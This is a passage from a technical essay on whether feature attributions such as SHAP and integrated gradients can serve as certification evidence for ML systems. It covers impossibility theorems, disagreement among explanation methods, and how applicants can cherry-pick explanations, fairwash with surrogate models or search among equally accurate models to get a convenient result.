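| Rises steadily to 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Rises to 1 at $t = 0.5$, then falls to 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Reading a score of 0 as "this feature has no effect here" is right for the top row and wrong for the next two. A positive score can also mislead, since the last two functions both score 0.5 but move in opposite directions. SHAP runs the model only at 0 and at 1, so the model's behavior in between cannot affect the score. Integrated gradients includes the slopes of −1 and +1 between those points but averages them to zero.

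A network with only two ReLU units can compute the function in the second row, as $2\max(0, t - 0.5) - \max(0, t)$.

### No rule for reading the scores beats guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The certifier has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near one input, such as whether a small rise in speed would raise the warning score. She also has some rule that turns attributions into an answer, perhaps "yes if speed scores above 0.1", and the rule may involve chance. Let $F_1$ be the set of possible models for which the right answer is yes, and $F_0$ the set for which it is no. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering yes when yes is right. Its specificity is its probability of answering no when no is right. Both count the model on which the rule does worst:

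$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in F_1} P(\text{yes} \mid f), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in F_0} P(\text{no} \mid f).$$

A person who never looks at the attributions and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any guesser's two figures add up to 1 in this way. The theorem is that for every attribution method that is complete and linear, and for every rule,

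$$\text{Spec} \leq 1 - \text{Sens}.$$

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Linearity matters for models that are sums of one-feature functions, because each feature's attribution then depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some of its weight outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or an average over all aircraft normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood doesn't determine its behaviour outside. The set of piecewise linear functions is already rich enough, and neural networks can represent these functions.

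The proof generalises the table. We take any model from $F_1$ and any model from $F_0$ and leave both unchanged near the input, so that the right answers stay yes and no. We then change each model elsewhere, where the baseline has weight, until the output at the input minus the average output on the baseline is the same for both. With one feature, completeness makes their attributions equal. With several features, we build each model as a sum of one-feature functions and change the functions one at a time; by linearity, changing one doesn't affect the other features' scores. The rule receives identical attributions from a yes-model and a no-model, so it returns yes for both with the same probability $p$. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$, which proves the theorem.

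The argument depends on completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. The baseline output may be unrelated to the certifier's question, so completeness does not guarantee that the scores answer it.

### Networks that nobody built to mislead

The theorem covers the worst case over all possible models, so it can't rule out that real training produces well-behaved functions for which the scores are a decent guide. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks and checked the attributions against the networks' behaviour. One task was recourse, which means finding a change to a feature that would move the output the way a person wants. The other was detecting whether the output depends on a spurious feature, one that should be irrelevant. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing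 on both. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

Even on a smooth curve, an attribution can have the opposite sign from the local slope. The function $f(t) = 3t - 2t^2$ gains 1 between 0 and 1, so the attribution is +1, but at $t = 1$ the slope is −1. For $f(t) = at + bt^2$ at $t = 1$, with a baseline of 0 and with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the signs differ only about 10% of the time. The rate depends on the family of functions, so this figure is not an estimate for the applicant's network.

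The sign was also unreliable in a more recent experiment on a trained network, the early language model GPT-2 Small. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activity in one layer as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained small classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from those features and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. Then they changed one feature at a time inside the language model and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

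Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP values had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The correlation between their sign and the direction of the effects was −0.05 for a linear classifier and −0.16 for a small neural network, neither significantly different from zero. For the linear classifier's weights, which are its gradient, the correlation was 0.41. Averaging partly explains the poor result for SHAP, because the scores were averaged over many sentences, and SHAP values measured from an average input tend to cancel when averaged. Scores for single sentences carried some information about direction, but their average correlations were only about 0.1.

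One weakness of the experiment that probably matters is that Xie and Al-Moubayed explained the classifiers but measured the language model. A mismatch could therefore mean either that the attributions were unfaithful or that the classifiers and the language model use the features differently. The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew in advance what caused a change in sentiment. The attributions picked out the affected features fairly well when the edit added a sentiment clause (0.79, where guessing scores 0.5) but hardly at all when it deleted the sentiment word (0.52). This measurement was also rough, because the preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction for only 70% to 77% of the edits.

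### What the certifier would have to know already

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. For a linear model, integrated gradients gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its difference from the baseline. Anyone who knows the model is linear can therefore divide the score by that difference to recover the exact weight, unless the difference is zero. The taxi warning's 0 for distance came from this exception.

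The result doesn't apply to the gradient either, in this case because the gradient isn't complete. If a differentiable model's slope isn't zero, the sign of the slope correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for a small enough change in the input. But how small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient. A model with a slope of +1 can have an output that starts falling after the input increases by a thousandth of a unit.

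Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out what extra knowledge makes an explanation informative. They start with the models that the recipient considers possible and discard those that disagree with the prediction at the input, then those that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second step has a positive probability of narrowing down what the model might predict on a random sample of other inputs. Exact SHAP values are uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP at an input depends only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can isolate those points in slices so thin that a random sample misses them, and its outputs elsewhere can be anything.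 SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth.

For gradients, a limit on how steep the model can be is not enough. The recipient needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope at an input is $s > 0$ and can change by at most $\beta$ per unit. Then for a step of size $h$,

$$f(x + h) - f(x) \geq s h - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2,$$

which is positive for every $h$ below $2s/\beta$. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, the certifier can be sure that the output is higher after any increase of less than 0.5. A complete attribution benefits from the same knowledge. In the one-feature case with a baseline one unit below the input, an attribution of $A$ implies a slope of at least $A - \beta/2$. An attribution of 1 therefore proves that the output is rising if $\beta$ is 1, but leaves room for a slope of −1 if $\beta$ is 4, and $3t - 2t^2$ is a function that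 uses all of that room.

So an applicant could make a gradient or an attribution count as evidence by submitting a proven value of $\beta$ with it. But many networks have no such value. A ReLU network has kinks where the slope jumps, as in the table above, and no finite $\beta$ holds at a jump. The applicant would instead have to show that the gradient stays stable in some region around the particular input, which Günther and colleagues prove is also sufficient.

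Being formally "informative" is a low bar, presented as necessary but by no means sufficient. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree of at most 3,000 levels. Because that depth is limited, the ensemble's SHAP values are formally informative, but a tree that deep can do practically anything a certifier might worry about.

Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative for a rich class of models, any finite number of them is too, so submitting more explanations doesn't help either. The result concerns only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, which makes it a bit less damaging than it sounds. Correct predictions on a thousand test images can't rule out errors on other images either, but certifiers accept them because random sampling makes it possible to estimate the error rate. Günther and colleagues leave open whether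 many explanations could support a similar probabilistic argument.

### When a zero means the feature is irrelevant

One such argument is for a claim certifiers care about, that the model doesn't use a certain feature. Engineers commonly average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. In the taxi example, this would reveal that the 0 is misleading, because an aircraft at distance 2 scores −1 for distance and the average absolute value over many aircraft is well above zero.

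The current practice of inferring from zero SHAP values that a model ignores a feature is unsound. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a model whose data lie on a ring in a two-feature plane. One feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every point on the ring, yet the output clearly varies with that feature there. This is possible because SHAP combines feature values from different data points, and some of the combinations fall off the ring, where the model's outputs can be set to make the SHAP values 0.

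They also found a fix, which is to shuffle each column of the data table independently and compute the SHAP values for the shuffled rows. Shuffling keeps each feature's range of values but breaks its connection with the other features. A feature's score is zero at every point this shuffling could produce if and only if the model's output does not depend on that feature anywhere in that region. If the scores are small but not zero, a similar result bounds how much the prediction can change when the feature is removed. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when it approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

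This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which concerns what can be inferred about a model's behaviour near one input from the scores for that input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the scores across a whole region to establish one global fact. Their result is probably the clearest case of SHAP scores proving something a certifier would want to know. The shuffled rows will include combinations that never occur in service, so a feature may fail the test because of behaviour that would never matter, but that is the safer kind of error.

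### Asking the model directly

A certifier who can run the model on shuffled rows can also run it on any other input, so an attribution may be an unnecessary step. She can test whether a little more speed raises the warning for a given aircraft by raising the speed a little and checking the warning. She can test whether the sign detector relies on the painted line by having someone edit the line out of the images and running the detector again. Bilodeau and colleagues argue from their theorem that, once somebody has stated the question precisely, repeated runs of the model can answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods.

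The theorem does not apply to this approach because the runs take place in the neighbourhood that the question is about. The approach is limited by the number of runs it needs. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed takes a handful of runs, but testing all combinations of changes takes a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of features.

Random search becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because the region where a model misbehaves can be a tiny fraction of the space. Suppose a model misbehaves only in one corner of the neighbourhood, covering half the range of each feature. With ten features, that corner fills one part in 1,024 of the space, and it takes about 4,700 random runs to have a 99% chance of hitting it at least once. With 20 features, it takes about 4.8 million. An image has thousands of pixels, far too many to search this way, so the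 question has to be about a few meaningful changes, such as whether the line is present. Attributions may still help suggest which changes to try first. A poor suggestion would waste some computing time but wouldn't weaken the evidence.

### Stable advice and useful advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can both point towards changes that would alter the outcome and give nearly identical explanations for nearly identical inputs. For those models, a certifier cannot avoid these problems by requiring explanations to have both properties.

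An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get the outcome they want by changing their features by at most some distance $\delta$, the attribution points in a direction that achieves it. The method is stable if the attribution is continuous. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$ and a person wants to raise their score by at least $\tau = 0.5$, with $\delta = 1$. Moving right works for anyone at $x \geq -0.25$, and moving left works for anyone at $x \leq 0.25$. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. If it is continuous, it must pass through zero somewhere between those points, and there it gives the person no direction even though moving either way would work.

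Existing methods fail on this example in different ways. SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which is right everywhere except at 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x^2$, which is never negative. At $x = -1$ it is positive, so a person who followed it would increase $x$, move towards the bottom of the curve and lower their score.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave a barely visible negative value, and LIME, given the person and background as separate segments, gave every pixel the same large positive value. A darker background would have made the picture acceptable, but none of the attribution maps showed this.

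The impossibility result has limits. Linear models avoid it when the person only wants to be placed in the preferred class, and so does any continuous model for which the inputs in that class form a convex set. An explanation could also list several directions where several exist, so that it doesn't have to jump from one to another. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict, which is clearly right for a person whose picture was rejected. A certification standard shouldn't demand both properties from a single list of scores, because applicants with quite ordinary models couldn't comply.

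### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that, however accurate a model is and however faithful its explanation, a certifier can't infer from them that the features the model relies on are the ones that matter in reality, or that they will still matter at the next airport or hospital. Accuracy compares the model's outputs with what happened, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, but neither comparison involves the process in the world that produced the outcomes.

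In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee published a study of networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the image edges and the small markers that show which side of the body is which. The maps were faithful about the markers. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources with different markers. The maps did not show that the lungs were a sound basis for a diagnosis and the markers were not, because judging that required knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

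Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it can't expose a shortcut that holds everywhere. Oh and Jin consider how staff position a patient for the X-ray. If sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital anyone can test, then a network that relies on posture and a network that relies on signs of disease make the same predictions on all the available data, and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but someone has to create that case deliberately and know what to vary.

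Oh and Jin address scientists who use post-hoc explanations to discover how nature works. For these scientists, an explanation can only suggest hypotheses to test by other means. A certifier often already has the knowledge about the world that Oh and Jin find missing. For example, she knows that a No Entry sign marks a restricted area and that the painted line beside it is incidental, because people designed the airport that way. She doesn't know whether the detector relies on the sign or the line. In medicine, and in other fields where the causes are uncertain, she would lack both the knowledge about the world and the knowledge about the model.

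## Disagreement among attribution methods and the choice it gives the applicant

Data scientists often see attribution methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. A certifier who doubts one set of attributions could likewise ask for a second from a different method, and feel reassured if the two agree. If they disagree, the certifier is left unsure which explanation to believe, and the applicant can choose whichever defensible explanation they prefer.

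### What counts as a disagreement

The data scientists were concerned when explanations led to different conclusions, but not when only the numbers differed. All but one thought that scores from different methods can't be compared directly, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear function and SHAP divides a prediction among the features. Most compared the top features (usually the first five to ten), their order and their signs. Many also checked particular pairs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

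Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features, ranked by absolute value, that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, work on any chosen set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

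Suppose a taxi warning has five inputs and two methods rank them like this:

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | speed | distance | visibility | heading | wind |
| B | heading | speed | distance | visibility | wind |

For $k = 3$, the lists share speed and distance, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Over all five features, the rank correlation is 0.4 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.7. The only difference between the rankings is that method B moves heading from fourth place to first. A rank agreement near zero is therefore weaker evidence of conflict than it sounds, and an applicant wanting to show that two methods agree would probably report a different measure.

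### Six methods on the same predictions

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For tabular data they used records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features and a risk category assigned by the scoring tool COMPAS, and 1,000 German loan applications with 20 features. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each dataset. Only LIME and Kernel SHAP could explain the tree models, which have no gradients. They also compared explanations of an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) that sorts news items by topic and a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs. They either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more than the usual number, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement.

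| Data | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs had a negative rank correlation for several defendants |
| News items | All pairs | Rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1 |
| Photographs, divided into patches | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Rank correlation 0.90, feature agreement 0.95 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation 0.001 |

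Disagreement was stronger on the German loan data than on COMPAS, and similar or stronger for the neural networks compared with logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features and model complexity.

Some of these figures need to be compared with chance. On COMPAS, feature agreement looked better than most of the other measures, but any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random lists have an average agreement of 0.71. In the news data, 11 words are about a quarter of an average item, and two random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02. A value just below 0.1 is therefore low but could still be several times the chance level.

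To see how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a preference for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data.

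Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The widely quoted figure that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do comes from 12 of these 14 people. This is weak evidence about the profession, but no one in the study described an established procedure that a certifier could adopt.

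### Why correct attributions disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the methods are defined to measure different things, and better software wouldn't remove it. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither of the first two methods agreed with either of the last two. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by a single positive number, so it ranks the features in the same order for every person. Gradient times input also multiplies each weight by the person's own value for that feature, so the order changes from person to person. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same order as gradient times input.

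*Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a value function (a rule for the model's output when only some features are known). Its protocol for investigating a conflict first checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. Comparisons could fail even that check surprisingly often, since one tool may explain a probability and another the raw score behind it.

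Changing the settings of a single method can also cause disagreement. The integrated gradients of the two-feature warning $3x_1 - x_2$ changed with the baseline. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns networks that detect floods in radar images, describes the same problem for occlusion, a method that covers part of an image and records how the output changes. Occlusion's attributions depend on how the engineer covers the image.

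The size of the neighbourhood can even reverse a sign. Take $f(x) = x^3 - x$ and explain it at $x = 0$ by fitting a straight line, as LIME does, to points spread evenly between $-w$ and $w$. The slope of the best line is

$$\frac{3w^2}{5} - 1.$$

The slope is about −1 with $w = 0.1$ and +1.4 with $w = 2$. Each line is the best fit to the points it describes, so an engineer can get either sign by choosing the width $w$.

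*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a general limit of this kind. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of a given type can achieve over the whole input space. For straight-line explanations of $x^3$ between −2 and 2, $d$ is 2. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least $d$. Local explanations can still be useful, but an attribution is incomplete without a stated neighbourhood.

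### Interactions between features

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that interactions cause SHAP to disagree with two other common tools, partial dependence and permutation importance. Partial dependence fixes one feature and averages the model's output over the data for the rest. Permutation importance replaces one feature with random values from the data and records how much the output changes. Laberge and colleagues write the model as a sum of one-feature functions plus interaction terms, and find that the three tools differ only in how they treat the interaction terms.

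The function $f = x_1 x_2$ consists of a single interaction when its features are independent and both average zero. At $x = (2, 3)$ the output is 6.

| Tool | What it does with the interaction | Score for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Leaves it out | 0 |
| SHAP | Divides it equally | 3 |
| Permutation importance | Gives all of it to each feature | 6 |

If a model has no interactions and these tools all fill in missing features the same way, they agree, apart from a constant in the partial dependence curve. Disagreement between tools that fill in features the same way therefore means the model has interactions. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that when the tools fill in missing features differently, correlated features can make them disagree even without interactions. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$ and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. A version of SHAP that ignores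 this correlation gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a version that uses it to fill in missing values splits the credit equally between the two features, although the model doesn't use $x_2$.

Laberge and colleagues address the disagreement by splitting the input space into regions where the model is nearly free of interactions and explaining each region separately. They grow a small decision tree, choosing at each step the split that most reduces interactions within the resulting regions. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. The tree split the data on that feature, and the separate explanations showed rentals peaking at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

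Laberge and colleagues tested the idea on 60 models and six datasets. Explanations agree better in any small region because the model varies less there, which shrinks all the attribution scores. They therefore compared their regions with random splits and with an ordinary decision tree built to predict the model's output. The ordinary tree produced the smallest scores, but their own trees reduced disagreement more, so smaller scores don't fully explain the improvement.

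The method doesn't always remove the disagreements. For a simulated robot arm, they remained in some regions even after the tree had created eight. For some regions of a bank's marketing data, Laberge and colleagues think it may be safer not to explain the model. The reader also has to understand a separate explanation for each region. The extra effort seems worthwhile, because a certifier would rather know that a model behaves differently in two flight conditions than see a single average.

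In an aviation trial with the helicopter maker Bell Textron, researchers explained neural networks that predict the load on a pitch link, a heavily stressed part that needs frequent inspection. A decision tree split the flights by how far forward the pilot held the cyclic control. Altitude affected the predicted load more when the control was further forward. This suggested that altitude has a stronger effect at high speed, and the company's experts confirmed that interpretation.

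### Averaging the methods or picking the most faithful one

Other researchers have proposed averaging the rankings from several methods, or reporting only the top features on which the methods agree. Laberge and colleagues object that neither proposal addresses the cause of the disagreement. In the cubic example, the average of −1 and 1.4 is 0.2, which describes neither the narrow neighbourhood nor the wide one. An average also depends on which methods are included. The average of the gradient, SmoothGrad and SHAP consists mostly of slopes, and replacing SmoothGrad with LIME might change the ranking.

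Reporting only the shared features is more cautious, but *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that methods that agree closely can still be "jointly wrong". LIME and Kernel SHAP may have agreed so well on photographs because both switch the same patches on and off. If the network reacts strangely to images with missing patches, both methods will make the same mistake.

Measuring the faithfulness of each explanation and keeping the best doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result can depend on what the tester replaces the features with. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a typical measure, the Faithfulness Estimate, which perturbs the features, records how much the prediction changes, and compares the changes with the attributions. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect alignment. In the two-feature warning,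 replacing each feature with its average changes the score by exactly its SHAP value, while replacing it with zero changes the score by exactly its gradient times input. Either method can therefore get a perfect result if the test uses that method's baseline.

Larger comparisons have since found the same kind of conflict as the randomisation and patch-blurring tests, which ranked guided backpropagation very differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that measures of faithfulness rank explanation methods differently, partly depending on whether the measure and the method work by a similar mechanism. An evaluator who uses only a few similar measures may therefore unintentionally favour a method. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that the measures also give conflicting results on tabular classification tasks, which leaves users unsure which explanation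 is most faithful.

More measurements may not resolve this disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the measures don't all gauge the same quantity. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, which can only be assessed against a definite claim. Different measures test different claims about the model, so they can disagree even when each works perfectly.

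This argument is convincing, so the certifier should first state the claim, for example that removing the painted line from an image hardly changes the sign detector's score. The claim then determines what to remove, what to replace it with and which output to record.

### Picking an explanation without falsifying anything

In a 2023 draft of its guidance, quoted in Laberge and colleagues' helicopter study, EASA asks the applicant to identify and document the explanation methods that meet the specified needs. The applicant, who has an interest in the result, therefore chooses the methods, and documenting one doesn't reveal how many others the applicant tried.

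Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe how a company can exploit this freedom without changing the model or the data. It can switch to another explanation method, change a method's settings or implementation, or, if the method involves chance, rerun it until it gets a convenient explanation. The explanation it reports is still technically correct. Rerunning also takes little effort. If one run in ten leaves out an awkward feature, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one explanation without it.

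Goethals and colleagues give an example using counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the model's decision. They ran ten counterfactual algorithms for one person whom a model had refused credit. One algorithm found no such change. Another suggested changing only the person's bank account status, and another only the person's other investments. One changed all 14 features, including sex, and set age to 278. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a company can get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. For this person, sex appeared only in the explanation with the impossible age, so the example is better evidence that a company can leave a feature out than that it can put any feature in.

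Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, try to say exactly when such a choice is improper. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the models under consideration, $\mathcal{A}$ the explanation methods and $A_f(x)$ the explanation that method $A$ gives for model $f$ at input $x$. The possible explanations are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

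A criterion $u$ ranks them, with a fixed rule for ties, and a reported explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first.

In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted her if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man, or if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. The bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, so it should report the first, which mentions gender. But after seeing both, it can announce a different criterion, the distance between the original and the changed applicant after rescaling each feature. The first explanation has a distance of 1.044 and the second has 1.025, so the bank can report the second and truthfully call it the closest. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The distance criterion would be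 legitimate if the bank had chosen it beforehand.

Under the definition from Hinns and colleagues, a bank whose real criterion all along was to avoid mentioning gender has not cherry-picked, because the explanation it reports ranks first by that criterion. They avoid this problem by assuming that the criterion is sound and fixed independently of the results. The definition depends heavily on this assumption, which an auditor who sees only the final report cannot check.

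They also tested what an auditor could detect. A simulated company explained predictions on census data but avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to be minimising distance, an auditor who reran its code soon found better explanations that it should have reported. When it claimed to be minimising the number of changed features, its first ten explanations were all consistent with the claim, and only 8 of the first 100 contradicted it.

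The task was even harder if the auditor didn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the restriction on sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so a good score on a quality measure doesn't show that the company reported everything.

### A simpler model that looks fairer

An applicant can also explain a complicated model with a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree that imitates it. The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) trained surrogates to imitate a model as closely as possible while keeping unfairness below a chosen limit. One measure of unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

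A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model and still show a much smaller gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a model approves 250 of 500 men and 170 of 500 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. A surrogate that makes the same decisions, except that it approves 40 more women, agrees with the model on 96% of people but has a gap of only 8 points.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested four kinds of model on four datasets. They found logistic regression surrogates with less than half the unfairness of the original and a fidelity above 92% on census incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit defaults and 81% on COMPAS. The result for credit defaults is less impressive because the original models were at most about 4 percentage points unfair. On COMPAS, unfairness was as high as 31 points, so halving it hid much more and reduced fidelity more.

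The improvement in apparent fairness also carried over to people whose data the researchers hadn't used to build the surrogate, so testing on a fresh sample may not expose a misleading surrogate. Sometimes the improvement carried over to other models too. One surrogate built to imitate a neural network on the census data had a fidelity of 95%, and its fidelity to three other models was between 93% and 95%. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest computing the range of unfairness among all surrogates of similar fidelity. If the range is wide, the applicant had a lot of choice over how fair the model appeared, and the fairness of the one surrogate in the application is weak evidence that the model is fair.

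### One of many accurate models

The applicant can also choose the model. Several models often reach nearly the same accuracy while treating individual cases differently. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, measured what an interested party could gain by searching among such models. They trained more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets, using ordinary choices of model type, settings, data processing and random seed. They kept those whose Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, was at most 1% worse than that of a reference model chosen in good faith. Then they counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision.

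| Dataset | Decisions open to reversal, Brier score only | With additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| German loans | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Home-equity credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Census incomes | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Additional checks on calibration, correct ranking of people, and fairness between groups reduced the problem but did not remove it. No single model reversed all these decisions, because the search could pick a different model for each person. That does little to help an opponent in court, who faces only one decision, or a certifier, who sees only one model.

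The search can also change an overall conclusion. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. Their estimate of the share was 0.32 with the reference model, but ranged from −0.11 to 0.48 across models of nearly equal accuracy. The additional checks narrowed the range to 0.01 to 0.32.

These experiments concern predictions, but an applicant searching among models has more options when the target is an explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that agree in their predictions and finds that their attributions can still differ. *X Hacking* (2024) describes a deliberate search for a model with a convenient SHAP explanation. An automated tool looked for accurate models without considering their explanations, and the researchers examined the SHAP values afterwards. Some of the models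 reversed the apparent direction of a feature's effect. Such a search may not find a suitable model in a reasonable time, but the applicant then loses only computing time.

### What disclosure would reveal

Chou and colleagues compare this kind of selection with a cruder trick, editing a trained model's weights by hand. If the model is large enough, the developer can change a single decision without changing any other scored prediction. Chou and colleagues assume that developers avoid outright lies for fear of penalties, but may describe what they did in vague terms such as "model search". The table gives the researchers' assessment of what an auditor would discover.

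| What the auditor receives | Hand-edited weights | A model selected from many ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the ability to query the model | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| Also a search plan filed in advance | Detected | Detected |

The third row matters most for certification, because full access to data and code sounds like complete transparency. An auditor who reruns the code gets exactly the submitted model, since the applicant did train it that way, but the files don't include the models the applicant discarded. Hinns and colleagues reach the same conclusion about explanations. Reproducing one proves that the stated procedure could have produced it, but doesn't show whether the applicant tried other procedures first.

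Existing rules don't close this gap. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, together with 11 court rulings, in fields such as insurance, hiring, credit, bail and forensic DNA analysis. In every field the rules required some documentation, and in most of them an authority could demand tests, data or code in at least some cases. None of the rules required developers to file a plan before they saw results. They didn't review aviation, but EASA's draft request to identify and document methods would belong in the first row of the table.

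### Fixing the plan before the results

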